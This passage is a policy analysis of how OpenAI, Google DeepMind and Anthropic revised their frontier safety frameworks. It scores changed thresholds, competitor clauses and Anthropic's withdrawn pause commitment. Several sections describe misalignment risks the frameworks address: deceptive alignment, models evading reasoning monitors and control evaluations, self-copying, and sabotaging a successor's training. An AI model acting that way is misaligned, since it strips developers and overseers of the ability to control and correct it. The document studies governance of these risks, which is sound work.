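The revision fails the clause-by-clause reading even if the removal of the persuasion category is set aside. OpenAI dropped its general commitment to test fine-tuned models and its rule to test after each doubling of effective compute, made outside audits optional, and raised several thresholds in biology and AI research. The result for the release rule is undetermined, because the new term "sufficiently" could mean more or less protection than the earlier cap at Medium.

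Overall, the result is mixed. For cybersecurity, the revision is probably a net gain, since OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold and added duties for internal use. Astra shows that these changes had practical consequences. For autonomy, the revision is probably a net loss, because the ability to replicate or escape no longer places a model at any threshold. The text offers no way to weigh the gain against the loss.

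On the justified reading, the new method of assessing safeguards passes because OpenAI identified a real flaw in the old one. OpenAI also explained that it replaced yearly safety drills because it considers continuous testing of its safeguards more durable. The revision as a whole fails because OpenAI did not explain why it weakened the commitments on audits, testing intervals and fine-tuning. It could have made a respectable argument for the fine-tuning change, at least for models that stay on its own servers.

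## Thresholds added, moved and reworded: Google DeepMind's updates

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework consists largely of aims, intentions and recommendations, whereas most of the clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI weakened had started out as promises. Comparing the framework's four versions therefore means looking at both what the company said it would do and how firmly it said so. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, but it removed its thresholds for self-replicating models and automated cyberattacks.

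The table shows each threshold with the RAND Security Level (SL) that Google DeepMind recommends for it. Version 1.0 recommended none.

| Ability | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquires resources and runs copies of itself | Removed | | |
| Weapons, non-experts | Helps amateurs with known biological threats | Helps low-resourced actors cause mass casualties with CBRN weapons, SL2 | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors do severe harm, SL2 | Same, SL2+; new lower threshold for significant harm |
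| Weapons, experts | Helps experts develop new biological threats | Removed | | |
| Cyberattacks, automation | Fully automates attacks on poorly defended organisations | Makes such attacks drastically cheaper, SL2 | Removed | |
| Cyberattacks, assistance | Enables amateurs to carry out severe attacks | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks tenfold, SL2 | Gives "sufficient uplift" for severe harm, SL2 | Same, SL2+ |
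| Manipulation | | | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, SL2 | Same, SL2+ |
| AI research, acceleration | Could speed up algorithmic progress, e.g. threefold | Can or did speed up AI progress, e.g. twofold, SL3 | Did speed up AI progress substantially, SL3 | Same |
| AI research, automation | Whole process, at a fraction of labour costs | Whole process, at a competitive cost, SL4 | Work of "any team" at Google, at a comparable cost, SL4 | Same |
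| Undermining human control | | Two levels, no SL | Two levels, "illustrative only" | One lower threshold, no SL |

### A first version with few duties

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* defines seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but leaves matching the safeguards to the CCLs to future work. The framework was not yet fully in operation. Google DeepMind aimed to implement it by early 2025, and the word "commit" does not appear in the text.

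Critics called this weak and unambitious, because Google DeepMind had described its plans for testing without saying what would follow from a bad result. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* also said it gave little technical detail about the tests. The criticism is largely fair, but one sentence comes close to a promise. If a model reached the warning stage before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. It could choose between these measures, but whichever it chose had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security.

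Google DeepMind was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. A footnote added a safety margin, under which the tests had to give a warning before a model came within a sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. If a model would reach a CCL at 600 units of effective compute, and it passed a test at 99, it would next be tested at 594, just before reaching the CCL. Anthropic's first policy, with the same margin, would have required that test by 396, which left more room for a delay.

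### Version 2.0: safety cases added, autonomy removed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) removed the autonomy threshold. According to a footnote, most of the advanced risk now falls under a new section on misalignment, and Google DeepMind's analysis suggested that ordinary deployment safeguards and level 2 security would be enough to address people misusing an autonomous model. The explanation is specific, but it depends on what the new section requires.

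That section deals with deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. A model reaches the first threshold when it is aware enough of its situation, and capable enough of getting around basic oversight, that without further measures Google DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of control. The proposed response is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second threshold when it could undermine control despite such a monitor, and the section leaves the response to that to "future work".

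Google DeepMind also outlined how a developer should argue that a model is safe. One argument is that the model cannot undermine control. The other is that a monitor would catch any attempt to do so, which the developer should check with a control evaluation, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. A model has reached the second threshold when neither argument holds. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called the approach "industry leading". The approach was more concrete than OpenAI's single sentence on misalignment at the time, but it imposed hardly any duties on Google DeepMind. Monitoring "may be applied", and the passage on safety arguments describes what AI developers in general "should" do.

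Google DeepMind also weakened other parts of the framework in version 2.0 without stating a reason. It removed the threshold for helping experts create new biological threats. The reworded weapons threshold might still apply to an expert with few resources, but not to a well-funded one. Google DeepMind also replaced the testing intervals with a statement that it "intend[ed] to evaluate" its most powerful models "regularly", which could mean more or less often than before. It kept the idea of a warning before the next round of tests but dropped the sixfold margin. If safeguards were not ready, the response now "may involve" a hold.

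The biggest gain was stricter requirements for release. For every misuse CCL, Google DeepMind now required a safety case, a written argument that others can assess, showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The company would allow general release only after a corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. Version 1.0 had listed this as one of several illustrative options. Version 2.0 also extended coverage beyond biological weapons to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

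The new security levels are harder to compare with the old ones. In version 1.0, the first step above the status quo corresponded roughly to RAND level 3, whereas version 2.0 recommends level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks. If "appropriate" security in 2024 meant at least that first step, the new recommendation is lower. But Google DeepMind had never said which step was appropriate, so we can't determine whether version 2.0 lowered the recommendation.

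The AI research threshold shows that even two numbers can be impossible to rank. The old example was a threefold speedup of algorithmic progress, and the new one a twofold speedup of AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's 2024 growth estimates (4.2-fold a year from computation, 2.8-fold from algorithms) can serve for a rough conversion. If computation keeps growing at its usual pace and only the first two sources count, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve

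(2 × ln(4.2 × 2.8) − ln 4.2) / ln 2.8 ≈ 3.4 times as fast.

If improvements after training also count and speed up equally, the factor is 2.7, the same figure Stein-Perlman calculated for Anthropic's threshold. The old figure of three lies between these results, so the threshold may have risen or fallen, depending on what counts as algorithmic progress.

### Version 3.0: what "sharpened" meant

Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The new definitions raised at least one threshold. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, but *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace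 of research, but has not yet done so, no longer meets the threshold.

One argument for this change is that Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can look for acceleration in its own progress instead of relying on artificial tests. If it uses every new model for research straight away, a model that can accelerate research will soon have done so. But a speedup takes time to show in the pace of research, and until it does, the framework doesn't yet require level 3 security for the model's weights. Someone could steal the weights and use the model during that time. Google DeepMind also removed the twofold example and replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates", a baseline that could rise as progress speeds up.

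Google DeepMind removed the threshold for automated cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations without explanation. The framework now covers such attacks only if they meet the other cyber threshold, which requires high-impact attacks and harm "at severe scale". This clearly weakens its coverage of a model that makes it easy to attack many small businesses but gives little help in attacking a power grid.

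Google DeepMind made the remaining cyber threshold stricter in one respect. Version 2.0 measured cost savings against the AI tools of 2024. If those tools had already halved the cost of an attack, a new model that cut the original cost tenfold would offer only a fivefold reduction relative to them and would miss the old threshold. Version 3.0 compares every misuse risk with a world without generative AI, so it counts the full tenfold saving. But it also replaced the tenfold requirement with "sufficient uplift", so the net effect is undetermined.

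The automation threshold is ambiguous because a model that can do the work of "any team" of AI researchers at Google could mean one that can replace at least one team or one that can replace every team. Version 2.0 required automation of the whole research process, so the new threshold is much lower under the first interpretation and almost unchanged under the second.

Version 3.0 also strengthened the release rule by requiring a safety case for every external deployment and, for models at an AI research threshold, for large-scale internal use. The earlier rule covered only general availability, so the company could give selected customers an early version without a safety case. Covering internal use is a real gain because a model that automates research could do harm inside the company without reaching a customer.

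The testing duty does not quite match the new rule on internal use, which depends on knowing whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind "conduct[s]" a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new model, and again when a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. "Conduct" is firmer than "intend", but a model used only internally has no external deployment to set a date for the assessment. The text mentions assessments "at various moments" during development, without specifying when.

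### The manipulation threshold and the misalignment section

A model reaches the new manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts while interacting with people. This must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind doesn't list the contexts or define "severe", and it labels the threshold "exploratory".

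Google DeepMind's duties all still apply despite the label, because manipulation is a misuse risk and every misuse threshold requires safeguards, a safety case and approval before release. Google DeepMind recommended only level 2 security because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have some defences. It also uses the threshold in practice. The table of contents of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists an assessment of about eleven pages against it.

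The exploratory section on misalignment is different because it imposed no obligations in version 3.0. Google DeepMind called it "illustrative only", set no security level and gave no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 changed the description of monitoring from "an effective mitigation" to "one possible mitigation" and no longer mentioned control evaluations. Since version 2.0 had said only that monitoring "may be applied", these changes reduced Google DeepMind's actual duties only slightly.

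However, the change undermined the reason for removing the autonomy threshold. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had explained that the misalignment section would cover most of that risk, but in September it declared the section illustrative. For the next seven months, the framework had no operative threshold for a model that could rent hardware and run copies of itself, unless the model also reached another CCL. Flynn and colleagues presented version 3.0 as an expansion of the company's approach to misalignment, which is true only for models that can speed up or automate AI research.

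### Version 3.1: thresholds for smaller harms

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark abilities that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. Unlike the framework's existing alert thresholds, which are warnings that a model may soon reach a CCL, TCLs have consequences of their own.

Google DeepMind tests whether a model is near a TCL. If the model has reached it, the company develops safeguards in proportion to the risk and assesses how much risk remains. An internal governance function must accept that risk before an external release. The company requires a full safety case only at a CCL.

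One of the two TCLs covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on a smaller scale than those the corresponding CCL covers. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, repeats the first of the old misalignment thresholds almost word for word, but the duties attached to it are new. Google DeepMind "will carry out" periodic assessments of the misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If the risk is unacceptable without more safeguards, "these will be applied".

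This repairs the main loss in version 3.0's treatment of misalignment and goes further than version 2.0. It also restores part of the autonomy threshold, since a model that could secretly copy itself would probably qualify. A model that could acquire resources and multiply but could not evade oversight might not qualify, even though a criminal could misuse it. Such misuse was the original concern in 2024. The second misalignment threshold is gone, but it had never carried any duty.

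The TCLs do not reverse the other losses. Google DeepMind has not set a TCL for cyberattacks, although automated attacks on poorly defended organisations would be an obvious subject for a threshold below the severe level. It has said only that it may add TCLs for other risks. The AI research threshold still requires the acceleration to have already happened, and Google DeepMind has not restored the sixfold testing interval.

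*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, considers the update an improvement overall and praises the TCLs for dealing with risks earlier. But it objects that the framework does not explain where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins, though that distinction is the only real difference between the two weapons thresholds. It also calls the stealth threshold "notably vague" because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. These gaps make it hard to say when the new duties begin, but even if they begin late, they give more protection than version 3.0 did.

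The second main change is Security Level 2+, which Google DeepMind now recommends for all three misuse CCLs. RAND has no such level. It consists of RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which may include teams that look for insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and simulated attacks. Google DeepMind justifies the cyber level by saying that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It gave the same explanation, word for word, for stopping at level 2 in version 3.0.

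Version 3.1 also weakens the framework in some small ways. Under version 3.0, a material improvement in a later version of a model was enough to require a new assessment. Now Google DeepMind must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk. In version 3.0, that possibility was the reason for the rule, not a condition. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, describes the added detail on risk management as editorial. Most of it is, but this condition narrows the duty to reassess.

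A footnote also allows Google DeepMind to skip the assessment for low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers. This reduces protection only slightly, because the governance function must find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

### Scoring aims and recommendations

The wording of the main duties changed as follows.

| Duty | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
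|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "aiming to evaluate" at fixed intervals | "intend to evaluate" regularly | "conduct" an assessment for the first external release | "conduct" one before that release, with an exemption |
| Security of weights | Measures that "may be applied" | "recommend" a level | "recommend" a level | "recommend" a level, higher for misuse |
| Safeguards not ready | "would put on hold", or add protocols | "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold | No mention of a hold |
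| Approval before release | An illustrative option | "only after" approval, for general release | "only after" approval, for any external release | Same |
| Models that could evade control | None | Monitoring "may be applied" | Monitoring "may be applied", as an illustration | "will carry out" risk assessments |
| Revising the framework | "reviewed periodically" | "review" periodically | "updated at least once a year" | "reviewed at least once a year" |

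If the test counts only what a text strictly requires, recommendations don't affect the result. The step from SL2 to SL2+ would make no difference, nor would a step down to SL1, so Google DeepMind could cut every recommended security level and still pass. It seems better to count recommendations, but to assess how firm the wording is separately from how strong the safeguard is.

A change can then be ranked if only one of the two moves, or if both move in the same direction. Protection rose when the security level for misuse went up and the verb stayed "recommend". It fell when "would" became "may" and the hold stayed the same in substance. It also rose in version 3.1, when the duties for models that could evade control became both firmer and broader. The change to testing in version 3.0 cannot be ranked, because the verb became firmer while the event that triggers a test changed.

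A revision that replaces a firm promise with a stronger recommendation is hard to judge. Suppose a developer has level 1 security, and the old text promises level 2 while the new text recommends level 3. If the developer has a 90% chance of keeping the promise, the old text raises security by 0.9 levels on average. If the developer follows the recommendation with probability *p*, and otherwise stays at level 1, the new text raises it by 2*p* levels on average. The new text is therefore better only if *p* is above 45%, and outsiders can't estimate *p* with much confidence.

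Version 3.1 still allows Google DeepMind to accept a lower security level than the one it recommends if it "otherwise assess[es]" the security as adequate. The subtitle of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the company as committing to a higher security standard, but the framework only recommends one. Version 3.1 did tighten the general conditions for accepting a risk. Version 3.0 introduced them with "if, for example", which made them only illustrations, and version 3.1 changed this to "if".

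### The advantage of a low baseline

A non-regression test measures change, so a developer that starts with few commitments has few to weaken. If Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had contained no commitments, every later version would have passed. Anthropic's first policy was much more detailed, which made a later failure almost inevitable. Comparing the two companies' results without comparing their starting points would favor the one that promised less.

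The low baseline also makes later gains look larger. Attaching a security level to a CCL was progress in 2025 mainly because the first version had not attached any. A verdict should therefore describe the baseline, including which duties were firm and whether they had consequences. For version 1.0, the description would list only a plan to test and a conditional undertaking not to let models reach a CCL without appropriate security.

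Yet even this baseline was not low enough for version 2.0 to pass every reading of the test, because Google DeepMind weakened that undertaking.

### Scoring the three revisions

**From 1.0 to 2.0.** The revision fails the clause-by-clause reading because Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy threshold and weakened the hold. The result on the overall reading is mixed. The gains are probably larger than the losses, since a mandatory safety case before general release is worth more than an aim to test at certain intervals, but this partly reflects the low baseline. The revision fails the justified reading because Google DeepMind explained only the removal of the autonomy threshold, not the weaker hold or the loss of the testing intervals.

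The revision from version 2.0 to 3.0 also fails the clause-by-clause reading, because it raised the acceleration threshold and removed the one for automated cyberattacks. Overall, the result is mixed. The revision improved protection for manipulation and limited releases, but weakened it for models that could speed up AI research and have not yet done so. It also fails the justified reading, because a general wish to focus on critical threats does not explain why a model's ability to accelerate research should no longer count until someone has used it.

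The revision from 3.0 to 3.1 narrowly fails the clause-by-clause reading because it adds a condition for a new assessment. It passes the overall reading. There is no exact scale here either, but to conclude otherwise, a reader would have to give that condition and a few smaller losses more weight than two new thresholds, better security and firmer criteria combined. The revision narrowly fails the justified reading because the changelog describes the new condition only as "more detail".

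## Clauses that let safeguards fall when competitors lag

A competitor clause ties a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do. All three developers now have such clauses. Anthropic began in 2023 with an exception for emergencies, and by 2026 it had made its rivals' conduct a regular part of its policy.

The usual argument for these clauses concerns marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to a world where other dangerous models already exist. If anyone can plan an attack with a rival's unprotected model, a strict filter on a second, equally capable model prevents little, because the attacker will use the first. This argument is sound if attackers can get the rival model, but it covers only misuse. A model that escapes its developer's control can do damage regardless of how well other companies protect theirs. Small risks also accumulate. If five developers each release a model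 that adds an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, each can call its share small, but the combined chance is 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

### Anthropic's exception, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first policy came close to rejecting this argument. Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models did not make the same risk from its own models acceptable.

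The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help to stop it. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this a "narrow case" and notes that the policy mentioned communication with governments only here.

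In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the exception but no longer required an emergency. The new footnote applies if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the U.S. government.

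The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules to help stop a dangerous rival. Under the 2024 footnote, an ordinary competitor with weaker security could be enough, on the grounds that strict rules at Anthropic would then achieve little. This marginal-risk argument does not fully support the new wording, which also covers a rival that is only "on track" to reach a capability threshold and so has not yet given attackers anything to use. The footnote also sets no floor, so Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards to the rival's level or below it. The changelog for version 2.0 does not mention the wider exception.

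Anthropic attached the footnote to the sentence about changing the policy, which suggests that its board would still have had to approve the lower safeguards and that the company would still have had to publish them.

### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that risk area, but only if:

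- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to show this.

OpenAI may release a Critical model whenever it judges its safeguards sufficient, as it did with Astra, and the clause lets it lower the standard for what counts as sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, which makes the clause sound like the only way OpenAI could release such a model.

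The third condition is the most valuable because it keeps companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. If two companies both had this clause, only the one with stricter safeguards could ever use it, and its safeguards would have to remain stricter than the other's. But the minimum depends on the least careful rival with a dangerous model, whose safeguards could be very weak.

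OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary case, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using any public evidence about other developers' safeguards. The three conditions don't apply to these decisions, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without telling anyone.

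### Google DeepMind's comparisons

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the social value of certain safeguards as "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It states that they would protect society effectively only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This observation does not change any duty by itself.

When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept less security than it recommends if its measures "match or exceed" those that protect similar models elsewhere.

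The security comparison applies to models that can speed up or automate AI research, but the release comparison does not. Leaving out the release comparison fits the limits of the marginal-risk argument, because some of the danger from those models comes from the models themselves rather than from people who could switch to a competitor's product. Unlike OpenAI's clause, these provisions do not require a public announcement, and matching other developers' security is enough.

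### Appendix A of Anthropic's 2026 policy

In version 3.0, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause and presented its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Appendix A lists the cases in which competitors' conduct affects what Anthropic itself must do.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it will do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
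| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |

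Both duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar.

The table leaves out the case that the earlier clauses were written for, in which a rival is level with Anthropic and has weak safeguards. Anthropic is then bound only by its unconditional commitments, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. It can proceed by arguing that its marginal risk is small, even if it considers the industry's overall risk high. If it does, it must publish an analysis of how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This procedure is more detailed than the 2024 footnote's, but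 describing advocacy is a lighter duty than investing significantly in it, as the footnote required.

### Starting high or starting low

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic began with strong safeguards under the older text and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the newer text, they say, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

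Suppose companies A and B are the only developers of highly capable models, and A follows one of the two rules. The table shows which safeguards A ends up with if it does no more than its rule requires.

| What A knows about B | Older rule | Newer rule |
|---|---|---|
| B is far behind | Strong | Strong |
| B is level and has strong safeguards | Strong | Strong |
| B is level and has weak safeguards, and A decides to relax its own | Lower | Lower |
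| B is level and has weak safeguards, but A makes no decision | Strong | Lower |
| B is level, but A cannot tell how good its safeguards are | Strong | Lower |
| B is level and has better safeguards than A's old standard | Strong | Stronger still |

The rules differ most when A lacks information. This is likely to be common, since Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies. In such cases, the older rule kept the strong safeguards in place, whereas the newer one requires only the lower ones. The newer rule's one advantage is that a very careful competitor can lead A to exceed its old standard.

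The more rivals a company has, the less likely it is to be required to have strong safeguards. The 2024 permission became available if any one competitor lagged, and the second duty in Appendix A applies only if none does. If four rivals each have an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the probability that all four have them is 0.8^4 ≈ 41%. In the other 59% of cases, at least one rival lags and the duty does not apply.

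The starting point also matters if both companies follow the same rule, because almost the same promises about how they will react to each other lead to opposite results. Two companies that start with strong safeguards never give each other a reason to relax them, while two that start with weaker safeguards never give each other a reason to improve them unless one gains a clear lead.

### Written or used

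A framework may permit a developer to weaken safeguards for years before the developer does so. One view is that the permission becomes a regression only when it is used, because until then nobody is less safe. Developers can amend their frameworks anyway, so a clause with conditions may even restrain them. Without its competitor clause, OpenAI could still rewrite its requirements, and it would not have to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals' when it did. Counting the clause against OpenAI would also penalise it for stating in advance when it might weaken its safeguards.

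The other view follows from the test's definition, in which a situation includes what rivals do. If the old text requires strong safeguards when a rival lags and the new text leaves that choice to the developer, the new text weakened the requirement as soon as it took effect. The developer's power to amend the framework does not change this, because the developer has that power under both texts.

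Another practical reason to count permissions when they are written is that a developer may not have to revise its framework to use one, so a test that compares versions might never register the use. A developer could add "unless a rival does less" to every duty, pass such a test each time, and later drop the safeguards without publishing a new version. A permission can also affect safeguards before anyone invokes it. Protecting model weights against attacks by states takes long preparation, and a company that expects to be excused has less reason to begin.

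Anthropic's 2024 footnote was in force for sixteen months, and Anthropic almost certainly never used it. Using it would have required a public acknowledgement, and the changelog doesn't record that any safeguard was lowered because of a competitor. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the reasons it gave concerned insiders and the ways an attack could happen. In February 2026, it wrote that the situation in which one developer pauses while others press ahead "has not yet arisen".

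Anthropic never used the footnote, so it was a regression only if the test counts permissions when they are written. Williams and Freund's reaction favours counting them then. They conclude that the footnote had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and they give this as one reason why the later withdrawal of the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others. The clause had made a further weakening easier to accept without ever being used.

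OpenAI has probably not used its clause either. The release of Astra would have been an obvious occasion to use it, but OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its safeguards, and using the clause secretly would violate its terms. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind has used its clause, because it compares its models with others in internal risk assessments. A test that counted only actual use would therefore be hardest to apply to Google DeepMind, whose clause has the fewest conditions.

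The chance of use still matters on the overall reading, where the size of a loss counts. If there is a 59% chance that a rival lags, the developer uses its permission to lower security in half of those cases, and each use lowers it by one level, the expected loss is 0.59 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.3 levels.

### Verdicts at the moment of adoption

Each verdict below concerns the competitor clause alone and counts permissions when they are written.

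| Clause | Compared with | Clause-by-clause | Overall | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No earlier text | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Exception for an extreme emergency | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release rule without an exception for rivals | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The 2024 footnote | Fails | Mixed | Fails |

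The 2024 clause fails the justified reading because Anthropic relied on an argument it had resisted in its first policy, without explaining the change. OpenAI's clause passes because its conditions largely limit the permission to cases where the reason for it applies. The less visible route through the Safety Advisory Group would not pass because it has no such limits.

Appendix A is mixed overall because it can raise safeguards above the old standard or leave them below it. It probably weakens safeguards more than it strengthens them, since a company will seldom have strong evidence about all its competitors. Anthropic argues that a developer acting alone may fall behind less careful ones. This supports lower safeguards when a rival is known to be careless, which the 2024 footnote already allowed, but not when Anthropic does not know whether its rivals are careless.

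Google DeepMind's general remark about industry-wide adoption passes the test under every reading because it removes no protection. A provision that limits a duty by comparison with rivals fails the clause-by-clause reading if Google DeepMind added it to an existing duty that had no such limit, but not if the two were introduced together, since no existing protection was then reduced. Any loss would be smaller for security than for releases, because the security levels were only recommendations to begin with.

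## A promise to pause withdrawn: Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Appendix A takes up less than a page of version 3.0 of the RSP, which came into force on 24 February 2026. The rest changes what Anthropic has to do when a model becomes dangerous. For each capability threshold, version 2.2 set safeguards that Anthropic had to have ready before it went further. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations.

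| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps novices build chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if a rival lagged | ASL-3 safeguards whatever rivals do | Rose |
| Model helps novices build radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Nothing specific | Fell |
| Model helps expert teams create new biological weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected | ASL-3 safeguards for more uses, and advice to policymakers | Fell |
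| Model can do a junior researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment | No threshold of its own | Fell |
| Model dramatically speeds up AI research | Security against theft by states | Security research, logging and alignment assessments | Fell |
| Model has the opportunity to sabotage Anthropic's work | Nothing specific below the junior researcher's level | Published account of abilities, monitoring and risk | Rose |
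| Model is in use only inside the company | Testing, with no duty to publish | Public report if the model adds significant risk | Rose |
| Model makes cyberattacks easier | Ongoing assessment | Nothing specific | Fell |
| Safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or a pause | No general rule | Fell |
| Anthropic prepares for a pause | Procedures and exercises | No requirement | Fell |
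| Model needs more than ASL-2 | Notice to the American government | No requirement | Fell |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. Most of the losses concern models more capable than those of early 2026.

### What the old text promised

Version 2.2 contained one detailed rule about pausing. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready, Anthropic had to monitor its other models during training. Once one of them became as capable as the first, Anthropic had to stop training until the security was in place. Training could then resume even if the filters against misuse were unfinished.

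This rule mentions only ASL-3, which Anthropic had activated in May 2025, so it had little remaining effect by the time of the rewrite. For more capable models, the duty to stop followed from other clauses. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". It also stated that a model able to accelerate AI research dramatically would require at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, meaning protection against theft by states. If Anthropic had reached that threshold without such protection, it would have had to stop, break its policy, lower the requirement under the competitor footnote, or amend the text. Part of the promise to pause therefore has to be inferred from these clauses, but the inference is sound.

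Version 3.0 has no equivalent. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" but says it cannot commit to this alone. It plans instead to complete "moonshot" research projects on security. Anthropic now promises an effort rather than a result, which is a clear regression at the AI research threshold. The regression is smaller for new biological weapons, because version 2.2 said only that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4.

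### Other losses

Anthropic also dropped a promise about misalignment. Under version 2.2, once a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 recommends a similar argument to the industry. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation for sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. It now has to describe the risk, and can meet that requirement even if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable.

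The new sabotage threshold partly makes up for this. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly use this position to make a later catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model inside an AI company might tamper with its successor's training. Since the threshold requires only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge, a model will probably reach it well before it can replace a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore has to report on misalignment earlier than before, but no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable.

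Anthropic does not explain why it removed radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund suggest that it may now consider them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The new text partly supports this, because it defines catastrophic risk by examples such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A dirty bomb would not do that much harm, but a nuclear weapon might. OpenAI did give a reason when it made a similar change in 2025. Anthropic also removed cyberattacks without explanation, though version 2.2 had only promised to keep assessing them.

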